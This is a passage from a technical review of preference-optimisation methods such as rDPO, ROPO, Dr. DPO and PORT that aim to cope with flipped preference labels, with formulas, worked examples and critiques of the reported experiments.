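With 80% correct labels and 20% flipped ones, the average loss is 0.313, the same as with clean labels. The flipped labels' effect also cancels out at every other margin and in the gradient.

rDPO corrects for wrong labels only on average, and only if ε, the assumed noise rate, is right. If the true noise rate is 30% and the developer assumes 20%, the expected loss is 0.83 L(m) + 0.17 L(−m), as though 17% of the labels were still flipped. If the true rate is 10%, the second coefficient is negative, and the expected loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Even with the right ε, a correctly labelled pair keeps pushing its margin up, because rDPO always adds 0.33 to its factor. In a large model that can fit each pair separately, other pairs may not counteract this.

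The results match this picture fairly well. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, rDPO scored below DPO on all six combinations of model and dataset with no added flips, and above it on all six when 40% of labels were flipped. Its correction for wrong labels lowers performance when there are few to correct. Liu and colleagues found the opposite on Llama-3-8B with no added flips, where rDPO's win rate was 82.1% and DPO's was 69.2%. That gain may come more from rDPO's larger updates than from its handling of label noise, since DPO seems to have scored well below what it could reach on that dataset.

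Qu and colleagues compared several corrections with DPO. They trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, with 20, 30 or 40% of the preference labels flipped, and GPT-5.1 judged the answers to 800 prompts. The win rates look low because ties were common. With 20% flips on TL;DR, rDPO won 45% of its comparisons with DPO and lost 13%. In all six settings, rDPO beat DPO and cDPO lost to DPO. Because every correction was compared with DPO and there was no run without flips, these results rank the corrections but don't show how much the flips harmed DPO.

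### Corrections that depend on the margin

Other methods treat pairs differently according to how strongly the policy disagrees with the label. Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues presented in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2025), changes how the losses in a batch combine:

L_Dr.DPO = −β′ log [ average of exp(−L(m)/β′) over the batch ]

A pair with a high loss contributes little to this average, so it has little influence on the gradient. In effect, Dr. DPO multiplies each pair's usual factor by σ(m)^(1/β′) and divides by its batch average. As β′ grows, Dr. DPO approaches DPO.

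ROPO replaces DPO's factor σ(−m) with

[ 4α / (1 + α)² ] · σ(−m) · [ 1 + α σ(m) ]

Liang and colleagues used α = 14 in their main experiments. With this value, the factor is largest when the margin is near zero and decreases on both sides. When the policy strongly contradicts a label, the factor falls to about 0.25, whereas DPO's rises to 1.

The next table shows each rule applied to a pair that the policy ranks correctly with a margin of 2. The cDPO and rDPO rows use ε = 0.2, and the Dr. DPO row uses β′ = 1 and leaves out the batch average.

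| Method | Factor with a correct label | Factor with a flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| ROPO | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.10 | 0.10 |

ROPO reduces the flipped label's influence from more than seven times the correct label's to 1.5 times, and Dr. DPO makes the two equal. In cDPO, the correct label's factor is negative, so training on a correctly labelled pair reduces the policy's margin.

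ROPO also filters the data, alternating between training and discarding the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. To keep the discarded prompts, it has the model write new responses to them and adds pairs that treat an original response as better than the model's own. With Mistral on UltraFeedback and 40% of labels flipped, DPO scored 82.7%, the new loss 86.3%, the loss with filtering 88.1%, and the full method 87.7%. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part, but in these results the new loss added 3.6 points and filtering added 1.8. The pattern is the same with 20% of labels flipped.

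ROPO's lead isn't all due to robustness, either. On TL;DR with no added label flips, it beat DPO by 16 points on Mistral and 22 on Llama. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset is already noisy. ROPO's extra pairs could also explain the lead, since they train the model to prefer the dataset's summaries to its own, and the test compares the model's output with the dataset's summaries.

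CompassDPO grew out of an observation about batches. As DPO training went on, Liu and colleagues found that a small share of pairs supplied more and more of the squared gradient size, while accuracy on validation pairs stalled or fell. Their method limits those pairs in two ways. After the first 30% of training, it mixes some of the reversed loss into the pairs that the policy contradicts most:

(1 − w) L(m) + w L(−m)

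The method first mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label. It uses cDPO's formula, but with a separate weight w for each pair instead of one ε for all. Most pairs have w = 0, and the average w may not exceed 0.3. The method then shrinks the part of any loss that exceeds the batch's 70th percentile. Each step helped on its own, but limiting high losses helped more than mixing in reversed ones.

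In PACMR-DPO, Qu and colleagues train a small network to weight each preference pair using the difference and the sum of its two implicit rewards. To train the network without clean labels, they translated prompts into Chinese and back, and rewarded weights that led the policy to the same preference for both versions of a prompt. The method beat DPO in all six settings, but its advantage on the dialogues was much smaller with 40% of labels flipped, where it won 41% of comparisons, than with 30% flipped, where it won 74%.

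The learned weights help explain this. On TL;DR with 20% flips, the average weight was 0.72 for unflipped pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones, so the flipped pairs' share of the total weight fell from 20% to about 10%. On the dialogues with 40% flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, and the share fell only from 40% to 39%. There, the policy had learned too little to distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. Training the network on clean labels didn't solve the problem, and that version's win rate was 39%.

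Weighting each pair by σ(m), a much simpler rule, did about as well in some settings. On TL;DR with 30% of labels flipped, its win rate was 61.5%, against 61.1% for the learned weights. If the weight is treated as a constant during the update, this rule gives pairs the same relative influence as Dr. DPO with β′ = 1. The two methods' win rates on TL;DR were within one percentage point of each other at every noise rate.

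### Weighting by the annotator's confidence

The methods so far rely on the policy to judge the labels. An alternative is to ask whoever supplied the label how sure they were. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) does this with an AI judge, PaLM 2-L, which gives a probability p̂ that the chosen response is better. The resulting method, GDPO, multiplies the margin inside the loss by 2p̂ − 1:

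L_GDPO = −log σ( (2p̂ − 1) m )

The multiplier is 0.9 when the judge is 95% sure and 0.1 when it is 55% sure, which leaves the 55% pair with almost no effect. This choice makes sense because the multiplier equals the net signal, 1 − 2ε, if the judge's confidence is accurate. For example, a judge that is 55% sure would then be wrong 45% of the time, and at ε = 0.45 the net signal is also 0.1.

With PaLM 2-XS as the policy, GDPO beat PaLM 2-L's answers on 88.9% of Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, compared with 86.2% for DPO and 83.3% for cDPO with the same probabilities. On a dataset of everyday plans, the figures were 85.5%, 83.2% and 76.0%. Each setting had one training run. PaLM 2-L both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so a policy that learned a mistake from its labels would score well if PaLM 2-L made the same mistake when judging.

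The same study found that cDPO was the best of the three at predicting which response the judge would prefer and the worst at generating good responses. Measured damage therefore also depends on what an experiment scores. Scoring held-out preferences, as Im and Li do, can rank methods differently from scoring generated text.

An annotator's confidence is useful mainly for close calls. It can't reveal a misclick, and a confident mistake keeps its full weight. The judge was over 95% sure of most pairs in the standard datasets, so confidence may make little difference there. The researchers had to build closer comparisons to see a clear benefit.

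An annotator's confidence in a label is unrelated to the token confidence that ConfPO uses. An annotator can be sure how to rank a response full of improbable tokens, or unsure which of two responses with predictable tokens is better.

### Hard pairs and mislabelled pairs

A high loss means only that the policy conflicts with the label. Either one may be wrong, and the purpose of preference training is to correct the policy when it is wrong. A method that ignores high-loss pairs keeps their wrong labels from affecting the policy, but it also discards the correct labels that would fix the policy's errors.

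Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on TL;DR and found that pairs with flipped labels made up about 34% of the fifth of the data with the highest loss. A filter that discarded that fifth would remove about two unflipped pairs for every flipped one. With ROPO's loss, the share of flipped pairs rose to 60%, but two in five of the discarded pairs would still have their original labels.

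Close comparisons are the hardest to sort. Suppose that 60% of clean labels would favour the better response in each of two pairs, and 30% of labels flip at random. At best, DPO can learn a probability of 54% for the better response. A correctly labelled pair then has a loss of 0.62 and a flipped one 0.78. By Liang and colleagues' theorem, the flipped pair is certain to have the higher loss only if the policy is within 4 percentage points of that optimum on both pairs. Midway through training, a policy will often be further away than that.

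Liu and colleagues try to reverse labels that conflict with the policy and only cap the loss on hard pairs. But they choose which pairs to reverse by the gap L(m) − L(−m), which simplifies to −m. The loss also depends only on m, so both steps rank the pairs in the same order. The method is therefore designed to treat hard pairs cautiously but can't identify them. Results got worse when the researchers allowed too much reversal or capped the losses too strongly, and they suggest that the method was then suppressing useful hard pairs.

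The same ambiguity affects *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, where dropping difficult pairs helped most on the dataset with known labelling errors but also helped on a cleaner one. Difficult pairs may therefore do some harm even when labelled correctly, unless the cleaner dataset also has errors. Reversing the labels on the difficult pairs and retraining could test this. The model should improve if most of those labels were wrong and get worse if the pairs were just hard.

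### From pairs to tokens

All of these corrections multiply a pair's whole update by one number. ConfPO changes which tokens make up the update, and affects that number only by changing the margin it depends on. The two approaches could be combined, for example by multiplying ConfPO's gradient by ROPO's factor. But Dr. DPO and ROPO train on the same tokens as DPO, so their better resistance to flipped labels doesn't show whether focusing on low-confidence tokens makes those labels more harmful.

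Im and Li's theory applies even less directly to the question. Each response in their model is a single token, so a method cannot focus on some tokens in a response over others.

Combining the methods would also raise a new problem, because ROPO and Dr. DPO use the policy's margin to flag labels that look wrong. In DPO, a negative margin reflects what the policy has learned during preference training, but in SimPO and ConfPO, the margin can be strongly negative before training begins just because the chosen response contains unusual wording. ROPO and Dr. DPO would then discount such pairs from the start, even if their labels were right.

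ConfPO computes its margin from fewer tokens, which could make wrong labels easier or harder to detect. Flipped pairs should stand out more if the selected tokens carry most of the information about preference, and less if those tokens mostly reflect phrasing. Liang and colleagues measured the share of flipped pairs among those with the highest loss, and repeating this measurement with ConfPO's margin would show which is the case.

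Flipped labels in the whole-response experiments probably did most of their damage through the low-confidence tokens that ConfPO would keep, because those tokens already account for most of the gradient in ordinary training.

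## PORT: giving suspect tokens less weight

PORT, which Zhu and colleagues developed for training on unreliable labels, is based on nearly the opposite view of large gradients from ConfPO's. Yoon and colleagues take a large gradient as a sign that a token matters for preference, so ConfPO trains on low-confidence tokens, which tend to have large gradients. But a token with a large gradient also moves the model further when the label is wrong, and in PORT's theory such tokens get less weight. PORT's practical rule follows this theory only loosely, since it lowers the weight of some low-confidence tokens and raises that of others.

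### From gradient bias to a token weight

PORT matches the two responses position by position, so the fifth token of one goes with the fifth token of the other. Position t contributes

δ_t = log [ π(y_w,t) / π_ref(y_w,t) ] − log [ π(y_l,t) / π_ref(y_l,t) ]

Each position then gets its own weight w_t in the loss:

L_PORT = −log σ( β Σ_t w_t δ_t )

If every weight is 1, this is the DPO loss. The weights change as the policy changes, but each update treats them as constants.

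To choose the weights, Zhu and colleagues work out how far wrong labels move the average gradient away from its value with correct labels. They call this difference the gradient bias. A flip shifts a pair's DPO gradient by the full gradient of its margin, so

gradient bias = β · E[ η Σ_t ∇δ_t ]

Here η is the probability that a pair's label flips, and E is the average over pairs in their true order.

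Weighting the tokens can shrink the part of the bias that comes from flipped labels, but it also distorts the gradient from correct labels. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper limit for each effect:

effect of flipped labels ≤ constant × E[ w_t η ‖∇δ_t‖ ]

distortion of correct labels ≤ constant × √(2 KL)

KL is the KL divergence between the weighted and unweighted data, and it is zero when all weights are equal. The method then looks for the weights, with an average of 1, that minimise

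E[ w_t η ‖∇δ_t‖ ] + KL/λ

where the positive number λ sets the balance between the two aims. The solution is

w_t ∝ exp( −λ η ‖∇δ_t‖ )

The weight therefore falls as the product of the flip probability η and the gradient norm rises. With λ = 2 and a flip probability of 30%, a position with a gradient norm of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.94 before rescaling, and one with a norm of 1.5 gets 0.41. If flips are uniform, η is the same for every pair, so only the gradient norm matters. Improbable tokens usually have larger gradients, so this weighting is a direct argument against selecting them.

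The argument depends on two choices in the derivation. First, the limit on flipped labels adds up the lengths of the gradients without regard to direction. If wrong labels push the model in many unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the limit leaves this out. Second, the target is the gradient that DPO would produce from all tokens with clean labels. Yoon and colleagues found that training on low-confidence tokens alone worked better than training on all tokens. If that is right, moving away from PORT's target can be an improvement, even though it is defined as distortion in the theory.

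### When the theory predicts an improvement

Minimising an upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller bias, so Zhu and colleagues also derive a condition under which a small amount of reweighting strictly reduces it. For uniform random flips at a rate of ε, it simplifies to

ε > E[ σ(−β Σ_t δ_t) ]

The right-hand side is DPO's usual factor for a correct label, averaged over the pairs. It starts at 0.5, so the condition fails early in training for any noise rate below one half. The condition holds only once the policy separates most pairs well, which is roughly when flipped labels begin to outweigh correct ones.

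The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so reweighting could still help earlier in training. But PORT uses the same settings from the first step, when the theory supports them least.

For α-uncertain noise, where close pairs flip more often, the condition is that a pair's flip probability exceeds its DPO factor. According to Zhu and colleagues, this holds whenever α is below 1, which means the labeller is less reliable than the Bradley-Terry model assumes. At α = 1 the labels follow that model exactly and reweighting brings no benefit. But their argument replaces the true difference in reward with the policy's own margin, so it assumes that the policy has already learned the true rewards. At the start of training every margin is zero and the factor is 0.5, while the flip probability is below 0.5 for any pair with a real difference in quality. The condition therefore fails at the start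 here too, although the paper says it naturally holds early in training.

Experiments with a pair-level method also suggest that reweighting works better later in training. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with RW-DPO, which reduces the weight of pairs whose labels the policy contradicts. With 10 to 30% of labels flipped, 17 to 42% of the pairs RW-DPO flagged after one epoch had flipped labels, compared with 24 to 50% after a second epoch.

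### The weight PORT uses in practice

Nobody knows the flip probability of a real pair, and measuring a gradient norm at every position would take many extra backward passes. PORT replaces both with a comparison of token probabilities. It pools all the tokens in a batch, normally 16 pairs, and ranks them by the probability that the policy gives them. A token's rank F is the share of pooled tokens with a lower probability, so it runs from 0 to 1. The weight is

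w_t = γ · exp( −ρ · (F_l,t − F_w,t) )

where F_l,t is the rank of the rejected token at position t and F_w,t is the rank of the chosen one. Zhu and colleagues set ρ = 0.3 and γ = 1.5. This γ only scales the weights and has nothing to do with SimPO's target margin. One figure caption in the paper gives the exponent the opposite sign, but the main equation and the explanation around it agree on the minus.

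The example uses an improbable token, with a probability of 0.05 and a rank of 0.1, and a predictable one, with a probability of 0.99 and a rank of 0.9. The table gives the rule's weight for each way of pairing them. The gradient column uses 1 − p as the size of each token's gradient and assumes the two gradients point in unrelated directions.

| Chosen token | Rejected token | Combined gradient size | PORT weight | Tokens ConfPO would normally keep |
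|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable | Predictable | 0.95 | 1.18 | Chosen |
| Predictable | Improbable | 0.95 | 1.91 | Rejected |
| Improbable | Improbable | 1.34 | 1.50 | Both |
| Predictable | Predictable | 0.01 | 1.50 | Neither |

PORT gives less weight to positions where the policy assigns a higher probability to the rejected token than to the chosen one, and more weight where the policy's probabilities agree with the label. This differs from simply penalizing low confidence. The first two rows get different weights although their gradients are equally large. The third and fourth rows get the same weight, whereas a weight based only on gradient size would be lowest for the two improbable tokens in the third row and highest for the predictable ones in the fourth.

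PORT resembles the pair-level corrections that discount labels the policy contradicts, and it has the same weakness. In the paper's example about the capital of Australia, "Canberra" and "Sydney" occupy the same position. Suppose the policy wrongly favours Sydney, with a rank of 0.5 against 0.1 for Canberra. A correct label then gives this position a weight of 1.33, and a flipped label gives it 1.69. PORT would therefore weaken the correction the policy needs when the label is right, and reinforce the policy's mistake when the label is flipped. If the policy instead favoured Canberra by the same difference in rank, the correct label would get 1.69 and the flipped label 1.33.

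That comparison is meaningful because the two sentences are identical up to the name of the city. After the name, one response continues "which was purpose-built" and the other "as it is the largest city", so the rule compares unrelated words. In the sorting example from Yoon and colleagues, if each word, punctuation mark and digit is one token, the wrong final answer, 1, lines up with the full stop at the end of the chosen response, so the weight on that answer depends on how predictable the full stop is. In DPO, which tokens share a position doesn't matter, because they all have the same coefficient. When the responses differ in length, PORT pads the shorter one, but the paper defines ranks only for real tokens.

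Zhu and colleagues tested the proxy on 8,752 tokens. They compared the rank difference F_l,t − F_w,t with the gradient norm multiplied by a flip probability from the α-uncertain model, and found a correlation of 0.45. A linear fit on the rank difference would therefore explain about 20% of the variation in that product. The paper doesn't report a correlation with the gradient norm alone, so part of the 0.45 may come from the flip probability.

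### Results with flipped labels

The main experiments used AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following dataset, with 30% of labels flipped at random. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B and Qwen3-4B with three random seeds per method. A reward model scored the answers on a scale where the starting model averages zero. GPT-4 also compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, with each pair presented in both orders. The win rate excludes ties and cases where the order changed the verdict.

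The baselines included corrections such as rDPO and Dr. DPO. They also included *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which adjusts β during training and filters the data, and SamS, which selects pairs to train on within each batch.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B, reward score | LLaMA2-7B, win rate (%) | Qwen3-4B, reward score | Qwen3-4B, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.66 | 56.8 | 2.18 | 46.3 |
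| cDPO | 3.18 | 60.5 | 2.38 | 46.9 |
| rDPO | 3.30 | 62.1 | 2.60 | 50.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 3.39 | 61.6 | 2.69 | 52.5 |
| β-DPO | 3.42 | 63.2 | 2.73 | 50.2 |
| SamS | 3.68 | 64.8 | 2.84 | 53.8 |
| PORT | 3.82 | 67.6 | 2.98 | 53.6 |

PORT beat DPO by 10.8 points on LLaMA2-7B and 7.3 on Qwen3-4B. The standard deviations across seeds were between 0.9 and 1.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. PORT's lead over the best baseline is much smaller. Zhu and colleagues emphasise its gain of 4.4 points over β-DPO on LLaMA2-7B, but SamS was a stronger baseline there, and PORT beat it by only 2.8 points. On Qwen3-4B, SamS had a slightly higher win rate than PORT.

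The two measures also disagree about Qwen3-4B. The reward model scored DPO's answers much higher than the starting model's, but GPT-4 preferred the starting model's answers more often. PORT's reward score of 2.98 suggests a large improvement over the starting model, while its win rate of 53.6% suggests a small one.

For safety, the researchers trained on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dialogues (about 42,500 pairs) and tested on prompts from another dataset, PKU-Beaver. Each cell below shows the share of responses that a safety classifier accepted, followed by the win rate in percent.

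| Method | 20% random flips | 30% random flips | 40% random flips | 40% flips, α-uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.45 / 59.3 | 0.42 / 56.8 | 0.38 / 53.4 | 0.38 / 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.52 / 65.1 | 0.50 / 63.5 | 0.48 / 61.8 | 0.44 / 58.5 |
| β-DPO | 0.54 / 66.7 | 0.51 / 64.3 | 0.47 / 60.9 | 0.43 / 57.4 |
| SamS | 0.53 / 65.9 | 0.53 / 65.8 | 0.46 / 60.1 | 0.43 / 57.0 |
| PORT | 0.56 / 68.5 | 0.55 / 67.6 | 0.53 / 65.9 | 0.49 / 62.5 |

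PORT has the best score in every column, and its score drops less than DPO's as the noise increases. Its advantage is smaller when flips cluster on close pairs. This makes sense because PORT relies on the policy's own ranking, and a close pair gives the policy little basis for ranking the responses.

Neither dataset has a run without added flips, so we can't tell how much of PORT's lead comes from handling wrong labels. Its win-rate lead over DPO grew from 9.2 points at 20% flips to 12.5 points at 40%. If the lead shrank at the same rate below 20%, PORT would be about 6 points ahead with no added flips. That is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that PORT has an advantage unrelated to flipped labels.

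### A larger β could explain part of the gain

That advantage may come from the scale of the weights. A rank difference lies between -1 and 1, so with PORT's settings every weight is between 1.11 and 2.02, with an average of about 1.5. DPO's weight is always 1. Even the most suspect token therefore gets a weight at least 11% larger than in the DPO baseline, and PORT reduces the weight of suspect tokens only relative to other tokens.

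Zhu and colleagues used β = 0.1 for all the DPO-based methods. Multiplying every weight by 1.5 has the same effect as raising β to 0.15, because the loss multiplies the weights by β. A larger β increases the effect of a given change in log-probability, so the policy needs to change less to fit the labels. Suppose everybody would prefer the same response in a pair and 30% of labels flip. The margin that minimizes DPO's loss is then 0.85, which requires Σδ_t to reach 8.5 with β = 0.1 but only 5.6 with β = 0.15. Staying closer to the starting model could by itself limit the harm from wrong labels.

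The larger scale might also help early in training. With 30% of labels flipped at random, the average DPO gradient starts at 40% of its clean size, and a constant weight of 1.5 raises that to 60%. Wu, Xie and colleagues, who developed Dr. DPO, trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and found that the policy moved away from the reference model more slowly over one epoch when 10 or 30% of labels were flipped. The benefit of a larger scale may be small, though, because optimisers such as Adam already cancel much of any overall change in gradient size.

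Earlier work doesn't show whether β = 0.15 would have improved the DPO baseline. In *β-DPO*, the best value depended on the data. A smaller β worked better when the two responses were close in quality but could lead to overfitting when they were far apart. Wu, Xie and colleagues found that with 40% of labels flipped, lowering β didn't restore DPO to its performance with clean labels, but PORT in effect raises β.

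PORT's tuning results suggest that the scale matters more than the token weighting. The researchers tried nine settings on LLaMA2-7B and measured how far the model separated correctly ordered responses in held-out data.

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1.0 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.232 | 0.293 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 0.092 | 0.262 | 0.309 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.245 | 0.265 |

With ρ at 0.3, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 more than triples the separation. With γ at 1.5, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the separation by about 5%, but raising ρ further to 0.5 lowers it below its value at 0.1. The best γ was also the largest tested. A row with ρ = 0 would have been the ideal control, because all weights would then equal γ and PORT would become DPO with a different β. Without that row, or a DPO baseline at β = 0.15, we cannot tell how much the token weights contribute.

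### How far the safety results can be trusted

The safety rate comes from 100 prompts with one response each, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.05. PORT leads the next best method by 0.02 at 20% and 30% flips and by 0.05 at 40%, which isn't enough to establish that it is safer than the strongest baselines. It leads DPO by 0.11 to 0.15, or roughly 1.6 to 2.1 standard errors of the difference if the two rates were independent. All methods were tested on the same prompts, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise but also means that the three noise rates aren't independent tests.

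The GPT-4 win rates add surprisingly little. Across all ten methods and three rates of random flips, each win rate is within 0.2 points of

22 + 83 × safety rate

With at most 100 comparisons per win rate, sampling error should be about 5 points, so two separate measurements would normally scatter far more than these do. The win rates for DPO and PORT at 30% flips, 56.8% and 67.6%, are also the same as those for LLaMA2-7B on AlpacaFarm. Zhu and colleagues don't comment on either pattern. Until someone explains both patterns, the win rates shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the safety results.

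The classifier can also give a high safety score to a useless response. The paper's example of a harmless answer is a response to a prompt about how to take a sister for a walk by the river and push her in. PORT's model describes a Mother's Day at home, with lunch and a trip to a winery, without refusing or expressing concern. A model that often went off topic like this would score well on safety without having learned to handle dangerous requests.

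A smaller experiment raises a similar worry about quality. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with batches of 1, 4 and 16 pairs to see how many tokens the ranking needs. The win rate rose with batch size, from 39.1% to 42.8% and then 44.3%, which supports pooling tokens from several pairs. But all three figures are below 50%, so GPT-4 judged this model worse after PORT than before.

### Whether the weights find the wrong labels

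A better test of PORT's mechanism would compare its average weight on flipped and unflipped pairs. Zhu and colleagues don't report these averages, but their measurements on 128 of Anthropic's pairs allow a rough estimate. Before preference training, the average token rank was 0.367 greater for the chosen response than for the rejected one in the better-separated half of the pairs, and 0.064 greater in the other half.

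Flipping a label reverses the sign of that difference. With ρ = 0.3, a flipped label would get about 20% less weight than a correct one in the better-separated half, but only about 4% less in the other half, where a reward model disagreed with the labels most often. The gap could grow as the policy learns, but a flipped position always keeps at least 55% of the weight it would have with a correct label. These reductions are small next to the gain of more than 10 points over DPO.

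The researchers also tracked the loss on these pairs over 30 training steps. Under DPO, it fell at nearly the same rate on both halves. Under PORT, it fell much faster on the better-separated half, which they interpret as PORT concentrating on reliable labels. But a larger weight also enlarges a positive margin inside the loss, so some of the difference could arise without the policy learning anything more. The experiment had no deliberately flipped labels, and the policy already ranked the faster-improving pairs as labelled, so it had the least to learn from them.

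A method can do well on flipped labels without locating the flips. Luo and colleagues compared RW-DPO with another correction, PLC-DPO, which mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label. Averaged over noise rates of 10 to 30%, RW-DPO won 54.1% of comparisons with a model that DPO had trained on unflipped labels, and PLC-DPO won 54.0%. About 40% of RW-DPO's total correction fell on pairs with flipped labels. PLC-DPO spread its correction evenly, so flipped pairs received only the share expected by chance.

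There is also a limit to what any weighting rule can learn from one label. Luo and colleagues prove that even a method that knows a pair's true margin d, and starts with even odds of a flip, will misjudge whether the label flipped with a probability of at least

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

This is 38% for a margin of 0.5 and 12% for a margin of 2. Looking at separate tokens doesn't solve the problem, because they all share the same label. Token weights make more sense for local errors, which Zhu and colleagues use to motivate PORT. However, their experiments flip only whole pairs, so they don't test that use.

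### What follows for ConfPO

Zhu and colleagues don't cite ConfPO or compare PORT with it, and none of their baselines selects or weights individual tokens. Their results therefore can't show that ConfPO does worse than DPO or SimPO with wrong labels.

PORT's theory is more relevant than its experiments, and in one respect it describes ConfPO better than PORT itself. The derivation assumes that the weights stay the same when the two responses swap places. This holds for ConfPO's mask but not for PORT's practical rule, where swapping the tokens in the first row of the earlier example changes the weight from 1.18 to 1.91.

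In the earlier example of a 100-token response, 60 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and 40 have a probability of 0.30. If ConfPO's weights average 1, each selected token has a weight of 2.5, and the part of PORT's upper limit that comes from flipped labels is about 2.3 times as large as with equal weights. This supports the worry about absolute amplification. But the update from correct labels on the same tokens grows by the same factor. The theory has no term for that benefit, so it doesn't establish relative amplification.

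The derivation also strictly applies only to ConfPO's DPO version. It assumes that flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed multiple of the margin's gradient, which is not true with a target margin like SimPO's. In the DPO version, the flipped-label term falls by about 10% in the same example. By PORT's measure, that version of ConfPO would slightly reduce the direct effect of wrong labels but cause a larger distortion of correct ones.

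PORT and ConfPO differ less in their practical rules than in the theories behind them. When an improbable rejected token is opposite a predictable chosen one, PORT raises the rejected token's weight and ConfPO keeps the token. When both are improbable, ConfPO keeps both and PORT leaves them at the middle weight of 1.5. The methods conflict mainly when an improbable chosen token is opposite a predictable rejected one, but PORT lowers the chosen token's weight by at most 26% from the middle value. Low-confidence tokens start with much larger gradients, so they still supply most of PORT's update. If PORT does resist flipped labels, it does so while still learning mostly from these tokens.

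## Other ways to choose or weight tokens

ConfPO selects the same tokens whichever response the label favours, so a flipped label reverses the update on all of them. PORT's weights depend on the label, so it could reduce the influence of a wrong label. Several other methods choose or weight tokens using different signals, and for each we can work out how a flipped label affects the weights and check whether anyone has tested the effect.

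In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the better response names Canberra, the worse one names Sydney, and a flipped label marks the Sydney response as chosen.

### Difference from a reference model

A token can be improbable because the model still has something to learn, or because nobody could have predicted it. *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), a paper on pretraining, separates the two cases by comparing the model in training with a reference model that has already learned from high-quality text. It ranks tokens by their excess loss:

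excess loss = (−log p_model) − (−log p_ref) = log( p_ref / p_model )

Suppose a story introduces a character by a surname that both the model and the reference give a probability of 0.01. The surname's raw loss is 4.6, so a rule based on low probability would select it, but its excess loss is zero. Another token has a probability of 0.10 under the model and 0.80 under the reference. Its raw loss is lower, at 2.3, but its excess loss is 2.1. Training on the tokens with the highest excess loss therefore leaves out wording that even a better model can't predict. In preference data, such wording often occurs in only one pair, so if that pair's label is wrong, no other label can correct it.

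*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025) applies the same comparison to preference pairs, which have preference labels, unlike pretraining data. Its method, Selective-DPO, scores each token in the chosen response by its excess loss and each token in the rejected response by the negative of its excess loss. It then trains on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores.

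Suppose the policy gives Canberra a probability of 0.20 and Sydney 0.50, while the reference model gives them 0.60 and 0.20. With a correct label, the scores are 1.10 and 0.92, so Selective-DPO probably selects both tokens. With a flipped label, the scores are −1.10 and −0.92, so it probably drops both. The tokens it keeps in flipped pairs are mostly those where the wrong label pushes the policy towards the reference model.

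A good reference model can therefore limit the damage from wrong labels. A reference that wrongly favours Sydney has the opposite effect, because the method then tends to drop the key tokens when the label is right and keep them when it is wrong. Dong suggests that a model trained with DPO on the same dataset could serve as a reference that needs less compute than a larger model, but that model would have learned from the same wrong labels.

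The pair's overall factor does not provide this protection. Selective-DPO computes the margin from the same log-ratios as the scores, and the margin equals −β times the sum of the selected scores. The highest scores are mostly positive, so the margin usually starts below zero whether the label is correct or flipped. Correct and flipped pairs therefore both usually start with a factor above 0.5, as if the policy contradicted every label.

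A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with DPO scored 13.4% on Arena-Hard. Selective-DPO scored 14.5% with a reference model of the same size and 22.5% with a 10-billion-parameter reference. A distillation method with the same large reference scored 20.3%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the stronger reference rather than from selecting tokens. Dong reports no test with flipped labels.

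### Estimated token rewards

Other methods estimate how much each token contributes to the quality of a response. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, present SePO, which gets its estimates from a small "oracle" model. They fine-tune a base model on the chosen responses in a random sample of the preference data, then train it with DPO on the same sample. A token's score is

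s = log( p_oracle / p_base )

SePO trains the policy on the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each chosen response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one. Like ConfPO, it divides by the number of selected tokens, so each counts about 3.3 times as much as it would in an average over the whole response.

If DPO raised the oracle's probability for Canberra from 0.20 to 0.40, the score is 0.69. That is probably high enough for SePO to select Canberra when its response is labeled as chosen. If the label is flipped, SePO selects the lowest-scoring tokens in that response instead, so it leaves out Canberra.

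This protection depends on an oracle that learned from the same kind of labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the DPO training data determines how well the scores measure each token's contribution. A random sample has about the same noise rate as the full dataset. However, SePO uses only the order of the scores within a response, so if random flips shrank every score by the same factor, it would still select the same tokens. But flips also add random errors that can change the order, and these errors average out less in a small sample. Consistent mistakes are worse, because if annotators regularly preferred confident but false answers, the oracle would learn to score those answers highly.

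Sampling has one advantage for noisy data, because the oracle never trains on most of the pairs it scores and so can't have memorised their labels. The oracle can also be smaller than the policy, by up to 16.8 times in the experiments. In the published version, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that SePO reduced GPU training time by up to 60%. The main experiments cover three general benchmarks and the use of weak oracles to guide stronger policies, but not flipped labels.

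*TIS-DPO* keeps every token and changes its weight. It compares a model π⁺ that favours good responses with a model π⁻ that favours bad ones:

weight in a chosen response = π⁺ / π⁻

weight in a rejected response = π⁻ / π⁺

Here π⁺ and π⁻ are the probabilities the two models give the token. The method keeps log(π⁺/π⁻) between −0.5 and 1.5 so that no token gets an extreme weight.

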